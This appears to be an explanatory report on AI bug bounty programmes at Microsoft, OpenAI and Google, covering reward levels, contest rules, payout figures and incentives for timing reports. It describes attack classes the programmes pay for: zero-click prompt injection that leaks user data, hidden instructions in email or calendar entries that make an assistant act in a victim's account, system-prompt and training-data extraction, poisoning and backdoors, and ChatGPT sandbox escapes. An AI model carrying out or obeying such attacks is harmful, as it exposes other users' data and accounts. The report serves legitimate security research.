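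Microsoft rates ordinary flaws in Copilot using its severity table for online services, where the rating depends largely on how sensitive the exposed data is. A missing access check is critical if it reveals another customer's sensitive data, but moderate at most if it lets an unprivileged user see only non-sensitive data.

Copilot's exclusions follow from these tables. Microsoft normally rejects prompt injections that "do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker", which rules out most jailbreaks. It also rejects reports in which the model only appears to run code, which is sensible because a chatbot can print convincing output for a command that no computer executed. Reports of flaws in OpenAI's models go to OpenAI, and people can report harmful content through a separate option that doesn't offer a bounty.

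Microsoft may also refuse to pay for a kind of flaw if it is already looking for a broad fix. This exclusion is much harder for a hunter to apply, because an outsider usually can't know which kinds those are. Microsoft could spend years looking for a broad fix for prompt injection, and a strict reading of the rule would then exclude many serious reports. However, Microsoft says it reviews each submission individually, and a report outside the Copilot rules may still earn something under its standard award policy.

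### How Zero Day Quest works

Each edition has an open stage, the research challenge, followed by an invitation-only live event. The extra rewards have differed between stages:

| Stage | Dates | Who could take part | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research challenge | 19 November 2024 to 19 January 2025 | Anyone | 50% for certain serious cloud flaws |
| Live event | 3 March to 3 April 2025 | Invited researchers | 50% or 100% for Copilot flaws, 20% to 100% for cloud flaws |
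| Flash challenges | Late March to 3 April 2025 | Invited researchers | One-off prizes of $15,000 to $100,000 |
| Research challenge | 4 August to 4 October 2025 | Anyone | 50% for critical flaws and listed high-impact attacks |
| Live event | Spring 2026 | Up to 45 invited researchers | Included a bounty for the workplace version of Copilot |

In the first research challenge, researchers reported bugs in Copilot and four groups of cloud products through Microsoft's usual form and under its usual rules. Microsoft could pay something for a duplicate report if it contained new information. The 45 researchers who earned the most won a place at the live event, with travel worth about $5,000. Microsoft also invited the top ten researchers from each of its 2024 leaderboards for Azure, Dynamics and Office.

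The live event lasted a month and included a gathering at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. For Copilot, Microsoft doubled rewards for the attacks that concerned it most, such as a prompt injection that steals a user's data without any action by the user. It paid 50% more for all other eligible Copilot flaws. Both bonuses applied only to flaws rated important or critical.

For the flash challenges, Microsoft instead planted targets in its own products and offered a fixed prize to the first researcher to reach each one. One challenge offered $100,000 for reading a particular document inside a test organisation's account, starting from outside the account. Another offered $100,000 for reading a particular email. The only Copilot challenge offered $50,000, more than the bounty's normal maximum for any Copilot flaw, for access to a named test user's conversation history.

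The 11 flash prizes totaled $505,000, and Microsoft did not combine them with its ordinary rewards and bonuses. A planted target makes triage much easier, because a researcher who can produce the contents of the hidden document has clearly gained access to it. It also limits the company's cost to one prize per target. The drawback is that researchers look where the company expects flaws, and no target covers a flaw that nobody at Microsoft has thought of. Microsoft did not say whether anyone had won a flash prize when it reported the first contest's results.

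For the second research challenge, Microsoft simplified the bonus to an extra 50% for every critical flaw in the five groups of products and for the attacks that some cloud programmes list as high-impact. Under the Copilot rewards at the time, this raised the reward for a good report of a critical prompt injection from $8,000 to $12,000, and the reward for critical code injection from $30,000 to $45,000. A good report of a prompt injection rated important still earned $4,000, so a critical one now earned three times as much instead of twice as much. This gave hunters a stronger reason to turn an attack that needs a click into one that doesn't.

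Microsoft invited top earners from the research challenge to the 2026 live event, along with people who had more than one valid report and had received an award for a critical or high-impact cloud or AI flaw in the past year. From 17 February to 18 March 2026, it ran a bounty only for these participants that covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other workplace software. The maximum award was also $30,000. The temporary incentive was a wider scope, which can attract as much work as a higher reward if hunters think a product has had little outside testing.

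### Was the doubled Copilot reward temporary?

Microsoft has described the November 2024 doubling of AI rewards in two ways. In Microsoft's *Securing AI and Cloud with the Zero Day Quest* (2024), Tom Gallagher, the company's vice-president for security response engineering, promised double rewards "starting today" and gave no end date. TechTarget's *Microsoft to offer hackers millions in Zero Day Quest event* presented the doubling as an example of the contest's multipliers, which made it sound temporary. In April 2025, in Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025), Gallagher wrote that the 100% Copilot multiplier "will remain active", which reads as though the company had only just decided to keep it.

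The doubling was permanent from the start. In the rules of the first research challenge, Microsoft wrote that it was "permanently doubling all Copilot bounty awards", while the other bonuses would apply only during the challenge. The latest revision listed for those rules is from 3 March 2025, before Gallagher's second post. The Copilot bounty's revision history lists an increase in award amounts on 19 November 2024 and no later entry that cancels it.

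The amounts also fit this explanation. Today's maximum of $30,000 is twice the original $15,000. If the 100% multiplier still applied on top of the listed rewards, the real maximum would be $60,000, and Microsoft would surely advertise it. Gallagher may just have wanted to reassure hunters, since the live event's separate Copilot bonuses had ended on 3 April.

Microsoft added new kinds of flaw to the award table in January 2025 and revised the table again in May, so even with a permanent doubling, some flaws may not earn twice what they did in 2023.

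### What the contests brought in

Results for the 2025 edition come from Gallagher's April post. *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Microsoft's figures for the 2026 edition.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Over 600 | About 700 |
| Amount paid | Over $1.6 million | $2.3 million |
| Advertised maximum | $4 million | $5 million |
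| Share of the maximum paid | About 40% | About 46% |
| Average payment per submission | About $2,700 | About $3,300 |

Submissions rose by about a sixth and payments by more than 40%, so the average payment per submission was higher in 2026. Better reports could explain this, but so could changes in the bonuses or in the eligible products. The share of the advertised maximum that was paid is a poor measure of success, because a company can lower it by advertising a larger maximum. In Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest* (2025), the $5 million was an upper limit on total rewards, and Microsoft didn't have to spend all of it.

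Microsoft also counted more than 80 high-impact flaws in AI and cloud services in 2026. SC Media attributed these to the live event alone, while the 700 submissions include the earlier research challenge, so at least about 11% of submissions (80 of 700) were high-impact. Microsoft's examples were exposed credentials, servers that attackers could trick into making requests, and routes from one customer's account into another's, all of which are familiar cloud flaws. The published results for both editions combine Copilot with cloud products, so they don't show how many AI-specific flaws the contests uncovered.

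Zero Day Quest awards are a small part of Microsoft's total bounty payments. Microsoft's bounty year runs from July to June, and each edition of the contest falls within a single year. Microsoft paid $17 million to 344 researchers in 2024–25. In 2025–26 it paid over $20 million to 562 researchers, as ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reported. The contest accounted for about 9% of the total in 2024–25 and 12% in 2025–26.

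In 2024–25, Microsoft received 1,469 reports that qualified under its bounty rules, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months* (2025). The next year it received 2,531, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026).

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment per eligible report | About $11,600 | About $7,900 |
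| Average payment per researcher | About $49,400 | About $35,600 |
| Eligible reports per researcher | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The contest's $3,300 average covers every submission, valid or not, while the year's $7,900 average covers only eligible reports, so the two figures don't show that valid contest findings earned less. If valid contest reports had earned the year's average, there would have been roughly 140 of them in 2025 and 290 in 2026. Bonuses probably raised the contest average, which would mean there were fewer. Microsoft would need to publish the number of valid contest reports to allow a direct comparison.

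eSecurity Planet linked the fall in earnings per researcher to AI tools, which let more people submit simpler reports. The figures partly support that. Researchers had slightly more eligible reports each than the year before, so their average earnings fell because the typical report paid less. Another possible cause is a policy from December 2025 under which Microsoft began paying for flaws in many products that no bounty had covered. ITPro put the effect of this policy at more than 300 reports and $800,000, or about $2,700 each. Without them, the average payment per eligible report would still have fallen to about $8,600. The wider scope therefore explains perhaps a fifth of the drop.

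### New effort or different timing?

A bonus can increase the number of reports in a contest because hunters do work they would otherwise not have done, or because they report the same flaws at a different time. Some may hold back a report until the bonus starts, while others may hurry to finish one before it ends. Both changes in timing add reports to the contest and leave fewer for the months around it.

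Monthly counts can separate new effort from shifted timing. Suppose a programme normally gets 100 valid reports a month, and a two-month bonus raises this to 150. These illustrative figures show what might happen over five months:

| | No bonus | All new effort | Half shifted | All shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month before | 100 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Two bonus months | 200 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Two months after | 200 | 200 | 170 | 140 |
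| Total | 500 | 600 | 550 | 500 |

The bonus months look identical in the last three columns. Only the other months reveal the difference:

share shifted = (shortfall before + shortfall after) ÷ excess during the bonus

In the "half shifted" case, this is (20 + 30) ÷ 100, or 50%. If the average reward is $8,000 normally and $12,000 during the bonus, the company spends $5.6 million over the five months instead of $4 million and gets 50 additional reports, so each additional report costs $32,000. If all the extra reports had come from new effort, each would have cost $20,000. If they had all been shifted, the company would have paid an extra $1.2 million and received no additional reports.

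A temporary bonus can affect customers even if it only changes when hunters report flaws. A hunter who reports a flaw in September instead of November lets the company fix it two months earlier, while one who waits from June until August leaves customers exposed for two more months. A shortfall in reports before a bonus is therefore more worrying than an equal shortfall after it.

To run this test on Zero Day Quest, Microsoft would have to count valid reports by the month they arrived, since payment can come much later. It would need counts for several months before and after the bonus, and for the same months in earlier years, because August may normally be quieter than October. The counts should also separate critical flaws from the rest, because only critical flaws and certain listed attacks earned more in the second research challenge. A similar rise in ordinary flaws would suggest that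 publicity or better tools were responsible.

Products outside the contest, such as Windows, would be a useful comparison. But if hunters left Windows to work on Azure, reports for Windows would fall and the contest would appear to have created more work than it did. Adding up reports for all Microsoft products would correct for this, although it would not account for hunters who came from other companies' bounties. A fall in reports after the bonus ends is also ambiguous, because hunters may have run out of easy flaws or be tired. Longer records would help identify reports that hunters merely sent early, since these should leave a gap of only a few months.

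Comparing the two research challenges could show whether hunters delay reports to collect a bonus. Microsoft's first bonuses began the day they were announced, so few hunters could have waited for them. By August 2025, Microsoft had already promised that the contest would return every year with new multipliers. A clear fall in critical reports in June and July 2025, with no similar fall before November 2024, would be good evidence of waiting. The incentive to time reports has since grown, because Microsoft (2026) announced that from July it would rank its most valued researchers by the money they earn. A bonus can now improve a hunter's ranking as well as their income.

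Without monthly data, the yearly totals allow only a crude version of the test. Microsoft paid $16.6 million in 2023–24, and SecurityWeek (2025) confirmed that the $17 million for 2024–25 included the first contest's $1.6 million. Payments outside the contest therefore fell by about $1.2 million, three-quarters of what the contest paid out. Microsoft paid 344 researchers in 2024–25, no more than the 345 or so that Microsoft (2023) reported for 2022–23. This is roughly what one would expect if the first contest mostly redirected people who were already hunting for bugs at Microsoft. But a handful of large awards could also change the total by $1.2 million, since the largest that year was $200,000.

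Payments outside the contest rose the next year from about $15.4 million to $17.7 million, so the second contest didn't obviously draw work away from the rest of the year. But that year is harder to interpret, because Microsoft had widened its scope in December and submissions increased noticeably in the second half of the bounty year. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* noted that Microsoft credited AI for part of the increase. The surge could easily hide a drop after the research challenge closed in October.

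Microsoft does not appear to have published monthly counts of valid reports for Copilot or for its bounties as a whole. The researchers' names it publishes every month can't replace these counts. Under the recognition rules in Microsoft (2019), which the company has since updated, the list of special mentions named each person only once a year, however many valid reports they submitted.

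## OpenAI's security rewards from 2023 to November 2026

OpenAI has also used lasting increases and temporary bonuses. Its security bounty opened in April 2023 with rewards of $200 to $20,000. In March 2025 it raised the maximum to $100,000 and doubled the rewards for one kind of flaw for five weeks. In November 2026 it raised its rewards for ordinary flaws much further and added bonuses that bring the maximum to about $172,000.

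When OpenAI raised its rewards in November, it promised the difference to researchers it had recently paid at the old rates. Such back-payment can remove a researcher's reason to delay a report until rewards rise.

| | April 2023 | March 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws | $200 to $6,500 | $200 to $6,500 | Up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product |
| Exceptional flaws | Up to $20,000 | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 before bonuses |
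| Extra rewards | None announced | Double for one kind of access-control flaw until 30 April 2025 | Bonuses for report quality, loyalty and new features |

All these amounts are for security flaws. OpenAI pays for other harms through a separate bounty.

### Small rewards at the start

OpenAI hired Bugcrowd to handle submissions and payments, and set rewards from $200 for a low-severity flaw to $20,000 for an exceptional discovery. Most bug hunters could expect far less than the maximum, since OpenAI's rules as of July 2024 listed $200 to $6,500 per flaw and gave the $20,000 separately as an upper limit.

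*OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reports that hunters found 14 flaws within 24 hours of the launch of OpenAI's bug bounty program. Most awards were between $200 and $300, but a single award of $6,500 raised the average to $1,287.50. If that average covered all 14 flaws, OpenAI paid about $18,000 that day, more than a third of it for one report.

OpenAI initially rates findings from P1 to P5 using Bugcrowd's scheme, but can change a rating if an attack is more or less likely or harmful than usual. It promises a detailed explanation when it lowers a rating. P5 findings are informational and earn nothing.

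OpenAI also anticipated a false alarm peculiar to chatbots, in which a hunter runs a command in ChatGPT's sandbox and reports it as a flaw. The sandbox is an environment sealed off from the rest of the system, and ChatGPT is designed to run users' Python code there. OpenAI requires anyone who claims to have escaped it to include the output of a standard command that identifies the operating system. It publishes what that output looks like from inside the sandbox, so hunters can compare the two before reporting. The check takes seconds and could save an engineer hours of trying to reproduce a mistaken report.

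### The 2025 maximum and the five-week bonus

In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI announced a fivefold increase in its maximum reward for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". The ordinary reward range apparently did not change, so the maximum rose from about three times the top of that range to about 15 times.

The effect of this increase on a hunter's expected earnings depends on the chance that a critical flaw will be graded exceptional. If a hunter thinks one critical flaw in a hundred will qualify, the extra $80,000 adds $800 to the average value of finding a critical flaw, or $8,000 if the hunter thinks one in ten will. The announcement didn't explain how to tell an exceptional flaw from an ordinary critical one, so hunters had little basis for estimating that chance.

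OpenAI announced limited-time promotions on the same day. The first covered insecure direct object references (IDORs) rated P1 to P3 and raised the reward range for them from $200–$6,500 to $400–$13,000, according to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*. An IDOR occurs when a service fetches whatever record a user asks for without checking that the user may see it. For instance, a customer whose invoice is number 1001 might be able to see someone else's by changing the number in the request to 1002.

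This kind of flaw suits a short bonus. Hunters can look for it with two accounts of their own, so they don't need to use other people's data, which OpenAI forbids. Staff can usually confirm the flaw by repeating one request, and developers can fix it by adding the missing check, so these reports are easier to settle than most reports about a language model's behaviour.

The bonus ran from 26 March to 30 April, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). It began on the day it was announced, so hunters could not save up reports for it. The 36 days were long enough to search for a familiar kind of flaw but probably not to learn a complicated new product.

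OpenAI used grants, which pay out before the results are known, to fund research with less certain results. In two years it had funded 28 projects from over a thousand applications, on subjects including prompt injection, and it then invited proposals on a wider range of topics. It also offered small grants of free model access for trying out ideas.

### The November 2026 increase

OpenAI announced its new rewards on 2 November 2026. It wanted independent researchers to look for flaws "that our testing may have missed", according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. That testing had become much more intensive. OpenAI's engineers use its models to find and reproduce flaws and to test fixes, an effort the company calls its Defense Factory. On the same day, it announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would join its staff in a "security sprint", using OpenAI's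 models to attack OpenAI's systems.

As internal testing removes the easier flaws, outside bug hunters have to work harder to find those that remain. This was also Google's reason for raising its rewards in 2024.

Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or its developer platform. If the old $6,500 ceiling still applied until then, it rose by a factor of about 4.6.

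A midpoint can quadruple without every hunter earning four times as much. If a range went from $2,000–$6,500 to $2,000–$30,000, its midpoint would rise almost fourfold, from $4,250 to $16,000, but the smallest award would still be $2,000. An average increase across three grades can also hide large differences between them. It would be more than fourfold if the midpoint rose sixfold for medium flaws, fourfold for high ones and threefold for critical ones. Hunters' earnings will depend on where in each range OpenAI places their reports.

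The maximum base reward for an exceptional flaw stayed at $100,000, and only the new bonuses can take a payment above that. OpenAI therefore put most of the new money into rewards for ordinary medium, high and critical flaws, whereas Google in 2024 had concentrated on the most valuable ones.

Google's results suggest that OpenAI's choice could be expensive. Suppose OpenAI had been receiving reports of 10 serious flaws a month and paying $2,000 for each, and the average reward quadrupled to $8,000. With Google's elasticity of 0.24 for high-severity and critical bugs, this 300% increase would raise the number of flaws reported by 72%, to 17.2 a month. Monthly spending would rise from $20,000 to $137,600, so each extra flaw would cost about $16,300, about twice what its finder received.

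That may still be a good price for a flaw that exposes private conversations. OpenAI also started from lower rewards than Google, and hunters who had ignored OpenAI's programme might respond more strongly than Google's regulars did. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* described the old amounts as rather low compared with competitors', citing the $5,000 that researchers at Parameter Labs received for a flaw that let them read private chats.

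### How OpenAI calculates a payment

OpenAI now multiplies the base reward by up to three bonuses:

payment = base reward × new-feature bonus × quality bonus × loyalty bonus

Punto Informatico described one of OpenAI's examples, in which a researcher in the top loyalty tier submits a high-quality report of an exceptional flaw in a recently launched ChatGPT feature. The article gives the final payment as $171,925 and the first two multipliers as 1.30 and 1.15. The loyalty multiplier must therefore also be 1.15, since $171,925 ÷ ($100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15) = 1.15.

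| Step | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward for an exceptional flaw | | $100,000 |
| Recently launched feature | 1.30 | $130,000 |
| High-quality report | 1.15 | $149,500 |
| Top loyalty tier | 1.15 | $171,925 |

Because the bonuses multiply, they add 72% to the base reward. Adding the three percentages would give 60%, for a total of $160,000. If the same multipliers apply to an ordinary critical flaw, its base reward of $30,000 could rise to about $51,600.

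The grade of the flaw still affects the reward more than all the bonuses together. Moving from the top of the critical range to the top of the exceptional one multiplies the reward by 3.3, while the three bonuses together multiply it by 1.7. Punto Informatico's example of an exceptional flaw is one that lets an attacker read users' messages, which sounds very similar to the flaw that earned Parameter Labs $5,000. The two could differ greatly in how many users an attacker could reach and what those users would have to do first. A hunter deciding whether to spend weeks on ChatGPT needs to know which differences affect the grade.

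OpenAI pays a 15% bonus for report quality because a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker can exploit it and judge the harm. The bonus adds $4,500 to a $30,000 reward but only $150 to a $1,000 one, so a hunter with a minor flaw has little reason to spend another day on the report. Google's multiplier for report quality varies much more, from 0.5 to 1.5.

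OpenAI's programme has five loyalty tiers, with larger bonuses at higher tiers. Researchers move up by taking part over time, and the top tier is called "31337", an old hacker spelling of "elite". The bonus gives them a reason to keep returning. Someone who would earn $40,000 a year in base rewards from OpenAI gets another $6,000 at the top tier, and would lose it by switching to another company's programme. Wang and colleagues found that veterans supplied more of Google's most valuable bugs after Google raised its rewards, so it makes sense to try to keep them. But they are also the researchers most likely to have reported to OpenAI without a bonus.

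Pogorelec reported that OpenAI also plans short campaigns, with their own pools of bonus money, for researchers who test newly launched features. New code has had the least outside testing, and a flaw in it can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. Offering bonuses makes more sense if OpenAI's main aim is to find those flaws quickly. One could argue that a company needs to offer less for flaws in new features because hunters are most likely to find them there, and Anthropic does pay less for them.

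A fixed pool limits what a campaign can cost, but it may make the bonus harder to predict. If OpenAI divided a $50,000 pool equally, 10 successful hunters would get $5,000 each and 25 would get $2,000 each. With a fixed multiplier, like the 1.30 in OpenAI's example, hunters know in advance what a find is worth, but the company can't be sure how much it will pay in total.

### When waiting pays

A hunter who finds a flaw worth $5,000 today and expects the reward to double in 30 days could earn $10,000 by waiting. But someone else may report the flaw first, OpenAI's staff may find it, or a developer may remove it by accident while changing the code. The hunter would then normally get nothing, because OpenAI credits only the first person to report a unique flaw that leads to a change.

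Let d be the chance of losing the find on any one day, and assume that it stays the same throughout. The chance of still having the find after 30 days is (1 − d)^30. Waiting pays on average if

(1 − d)^30 × $10,000 > $5,000

so (1 − d)^30 must be greater than one half. This is true only when d is below about 2.3%. If d is 1%, the hunter keeps the find 74% of the time, and waiting is worth about $7,400 on average. If d is 5%, it is worth only about $2,100, and the hunter should report at once.

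For a reward that rises by a factor of m after n days, the general condition is:

d < 1 − m^(−1/n)

Waiting pays when the daily chance of losing the find is below these values:

| Increase in reward | 7 days away | 30 days away | 90 days away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Double | 9.4% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Fourfold | 18.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

Almost any hunter might be tempted to wait a week for a large increase, but only those who feel sure that nobody else is close to finding the same bug would be tempted to wait three months for a 30% bonus. Uncertainty about the increase also makes waiting less attractive. If a hunter thinks the reward is equally likely to double or stay the same, the average increase is 50%, and the 30-day threshold falls from 2.3% to 1.3%.

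The value of d varies greatly between flaws. It is high for a flaw in a new ChatGPT feature that thousands of people may be testing, and low for a strange interaction between two old systems that might remain undiscovered for years. Hunters with the most unusual finds therefore have the strongest reason to wait, and the company may want those finds most. Internal testing with AI tools raises d for every hunter, so an effort like the Defense Factory discourages waiting even when it does not find a particular hunter's flaw.

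OpenAI requires researchers to report flaws promptly, but this rule is hard to enforce because OpenAI usually cannot know when a researcher first understood what they had found.

### When back-payment removes the reason to wait

OpenAI applied the November 2026 ranges to every report it had received but not yet rewarded. It also promised to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the 30 days before the announcement if the flaw would have earned more under the new ranges. Pogorelec added that this calculation covers base and loyalty awards.

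For example, if OpenAI had paid a researcher $5,000 on 10 October for a flaw that would earn $20,000 under the new ranges, the researcher would get another $15,000, plus any loyalty award. A researcher paid $5,000 on 1 October would get nothing more, because that payment came 32 days before the announcement.

If hunters know that an increase will come with back-payment, and that their report will qualify, they should report immediately. They will get the higher reward either way, and waiting only adds the risk of losing it. This is true for any value of d above zero. Whether a report qualifies depends on how long OpenAI takes to award the bounty:

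days until the increase ≤ days from report to award + 30

Suppose a doubling is 45 days away and OpenAI takes 20 days to award a $5,000 bounty. The award comes 25 days before the increase, so a hunter who reports today gets $10,000. If OpenAI takes only 10 days, the award comes 35 days before the increase and the hunter gets $5,000. With d at 1%, waiting the full 45 days to report would be worth about $6,400 on average. Faster payment, which hunters normally want, gives them less protection under this rule. OpenAI could avoid this by counting from the report date and using a longer window.

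A short back-payment window can even encourage some hunters to wait. Suppose the reward will double in 90 days and an award takes 20 days. Without back-payment, a hunter would have to wait all 90 days to get the doubled reward, which is worthwhile only if the daily risk d is below 0.8%. With back-payment, the hunter can report after 40 days and still qualify, which is worthwhile if d is below 1.7%. Hunters whose daily risk is between those two values would report at once without back-payment, but do better by waiting 40 days with it. They would need to know the date of the increase months ahead, which is unusual for a lasting increase but quite possible with an annual contest like Microsoft's.

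OpenAI's back-payment calculation covers only base and loyalty awards, so a hunter who expects a bonus campaign next month could still gain by holding a report until it starts. For a 30% bonus, however, waiting 30 days pays only if d, the daily chance of losing the flaw, is below 0.9%. For a newly launched feature, the chance is probably well above that, because the campaign will attract other hunters.

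Last, OpenAI made this promise for one increase and does not appear to have promised the same for future ones. Suppose a hunter expects rewards to double in 30 days and thinks there is a 50% chance of back-payment. Reporting a $5,000 flaw today is then worth $7,500 on average, so waiting pays only if d is below about 1%. If the chance of back-payment is 90%, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. A standing promise would discourage waiting even more, and would cost OpenAI nothing until it next raised its rewards.

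Few researchers can have held back reports to wait for the November increase unless they expected it, so the extra money for old reports revealed few, if any, additional flaws to OpenAI at the time. The main benefit of the extra money is that researchers now have some reason to expect fair treatment at the next increase. It also spared OpenAI disputes with researchers who had been paid shortly before the increase.

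### What the programme has found

eWeek reported that OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions between April 2023, when its bug bounty program launched, and late March 2025, which is about nine a month. A second-hand count gives a total of 409 by March 2026. If that is right, OpenAI rewarded about 200 submissions in the following year, or nearly 17 a month.

The higher maximum may have contributed to the rise, but OpenAI was also launching products that gave hunters more to test, and AI tools were making flaws easier to find. The five-week bonus cannot explain much of the rise, which lasted a year. OpenAI does not appear to have published its total payments, and the $1,287.50 average from the first day is a poor guide to later rewards.

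OpenAI also does not appear to have published any results for the 2025 bonus, and its internal records might not have been enough to measure the effect. At nine rewarded submissions a month, it would normally expect about 11 in 36 days, perhaps three of them IDORs. If the bonus had doubled the IDORs to six, the increase would have been hard to distinguish from chance, because a programme that averages three would get six or more in about one such period in 12 without a bonus.

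The November 2026 increase should be easier to study because it is lasting, much larger and covers many more flaws, but by early December it had been in force for only a month. AI tools will probably bring in more reports whatever OpenAI pays, so a simple before-and-after count would exaggerate the effect of the higher rewards. OpenAI announced higher midpoint rewards for medium, high and critical flaws. If rewards for low-severity flaws stayed the same, those flaws could serve as a rough comparison group, although some hunters may switch from minor flaws to serious ones.

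## How Google decides which AI flaws to pay for

Google published its first criteria for AI flaws in October 2023 and replaced them two years later with a separate AI programme. Under both sets of rules, it pays for attacks through an AI system that harm another user or expose Google's own secrets, but not for a model merely giving a bad answer to the person using it.

Under Google's 2025 programme, a bug hunter can earn $20,000 or more for showing that text hidden in an email or calendar entry makes Google's AI take a harmful action in someone else's account. This is a form of prompt injection, which some news reports wrongly said the programme excludes altogether.

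### The 2023 criteria

Google's red team, the employees who attack its systems to test them, had already described the attacks on AI that it considered most realistic. Google (2023) turned that work into a list of scenarios:

| Kind of attack | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Injections the victim can't see that change the victim's account or property; injections into tools whose output decides something about a victim; extracting a system prompt that contains sensitive information | Jailbreaks, false statements and other bad content in the user's own session |
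| Training data extraction | Recovering sensitive, non-public text word for word | Recovering public or harmless text |
| Manipulating models | Backdoors and poisoned training data, if the model's output changes a victim's account or data | The same attacks without that effect |
| Adversarial perturbation | Inputs that reliably fool a security control | Wrong classifications with no plausible route to harm |
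| Model theft | Extracting the exact design or parameters of a confidential model | Inexact copies, or details of models that aren't confidential |

Most in-scope scenarios require a victim. Google pays nothing for a report of poisoned training data that makes a model insult customers, but it may pay if the poisoning makes the model delete their files. Adversarial perturbation means designing an input that a model will misjudge. A string of characters that always gets malicious files past an AI scanner would qualify, but an input that makes a photo app mistake a cat for a toaster would not.

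Google was slightly more lenient than Microsoft about system prompts, which Microsoft excludes even when they are sensitive. Google was stricter about training data, because an attacker had to recover the text itself, not just show that the data included a confidential record.

Google also excluded harm that people could already do with other tools. One of its examples is a harmful question whose answer is already online. Without this exclusion, bug hunters could earn money by getting a chatbot to repeat a public web page. The rule is harder to defend when a model makes a harm much easier that was already possible. A dangerous answer may be scattered across a dozen technical papers that an untrained person would never find or understand, and Google's example doesn't distinguish that case from a single web page.

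Its other example is out of date. Google ruled out rewards for using an AI product to find flaws in open-source software because free code-checking tools could already do that. By 2026, as Keverenge notes, Google's own AI agents were finding flaws that humans had missed for years. The exclusion is still sensible, but the better reason for it is that a model's ability to find bugs in other software isn't a flaw in the model.

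Google also pays nothing for known issues, as in its other bounties, so some hunters will spend weeks on a flaw that staff are already fixing. The rules of the Abuse programme, which covered AI flaws at the time, also let the panel pay a single reward for several closely related reports. Suppose two hunters write different hidden instructions that leak email through the same careless handling of web links. One repair would stop both attacks, so the panel could reasonably treat them as one flaw.

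Google sends copyright complaints to a separate channel. A security engineer can't determine whether a model's output infringes copyright just by reproducing the output, because infringement depends on who owns the original and how much of it the model copied.

### Problems with the first rules

According to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024), Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in a little over a year and paid more than $50,000 for them. About one in six led a product team to make a change, which is similar to the rate across Google's bounties. That is roughly 23 reports, so Google paid about $2,100 for each one that led to a change.

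They were harder to check, though. Brown and Jaycox explain that staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video, and that a flaw may disappear and come back as Google adjusts a model. When an attack fails, staff can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries.

If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it work (0.99^100). To have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, the tester needs about 300 attempts. At one minute per attempt, that takes five hours for a single report, and five of every six reports lead to no change.

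When Google launched the new programme in October 2025, two of its security engineering managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, agreed with hunters that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". They also said there had been confusion about how Google handled AI-related abuse, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

That confusion is understandable, because Google's old rules defined a security vulnerability as a loophole that needs a fix and an abuse risk as a useful feature that people can misuse. A hidden instruction that makes an assistant leak email is arguably both. The leak needs a fix, but it depends on the assistant's ability to read email, which Google wants to keep.

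The classification could make a large difference to the reward. In the Abuse programme, Google rated an attack's probability and its impact. An attack rated high on both could earn up to $13,337. One rated high on one and medium on the other could earn $3,133.70–$5,000, and one rated low on both earned only a public credit. The general programme paid far more for the worst security flaws. A hunter who found an AI flaw therefore had to guess which programme's reward table would apply and, if it was the Abuse programme's, how Google would rate the attack's probability and impact.

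### The AI programme of October 2025

Google moved AI flaws into their own programme on 6 October 2025, with one reward table for security and abuse. A single panel now reviews each report and pays the highest reward for which it qualifies. The table has eight categories. Google labels the first two S1 and S2 and the others A1 to A6, presumably for "security" and "abuse":

| Category | What the attack does | Maximum base reward in flagship products |
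|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks a victim's private information without approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting content on a Google site that could convincingly deceive other users | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a confidential model's complete parameters | $5,000 |
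| Context manipulation | Lastingly alters a victim's AI environment, with little action by the victim | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Takes data from somewhere that should be out of reach | Lower |
| Unauthorised product usage | Turns on server features without permission | Lower |
| Denial of service | Persistently stops a service from working | Lower |

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the categories and the top rewards. The $5,000 amounts come from McDade's *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (2025) and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. The smallest listed payment is $100, for denial of service, according to VPNHub's *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*.

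Rewards also depend on the product. The flagship tier includes Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. AI Studio, Jules and the less central Workspace applications are in the standard tier, and most other AI features are in a third tier. The maximum reward for a rogue action is $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. For data theft, the maximum is $15,000 in both tiers and $10,000 in the third.

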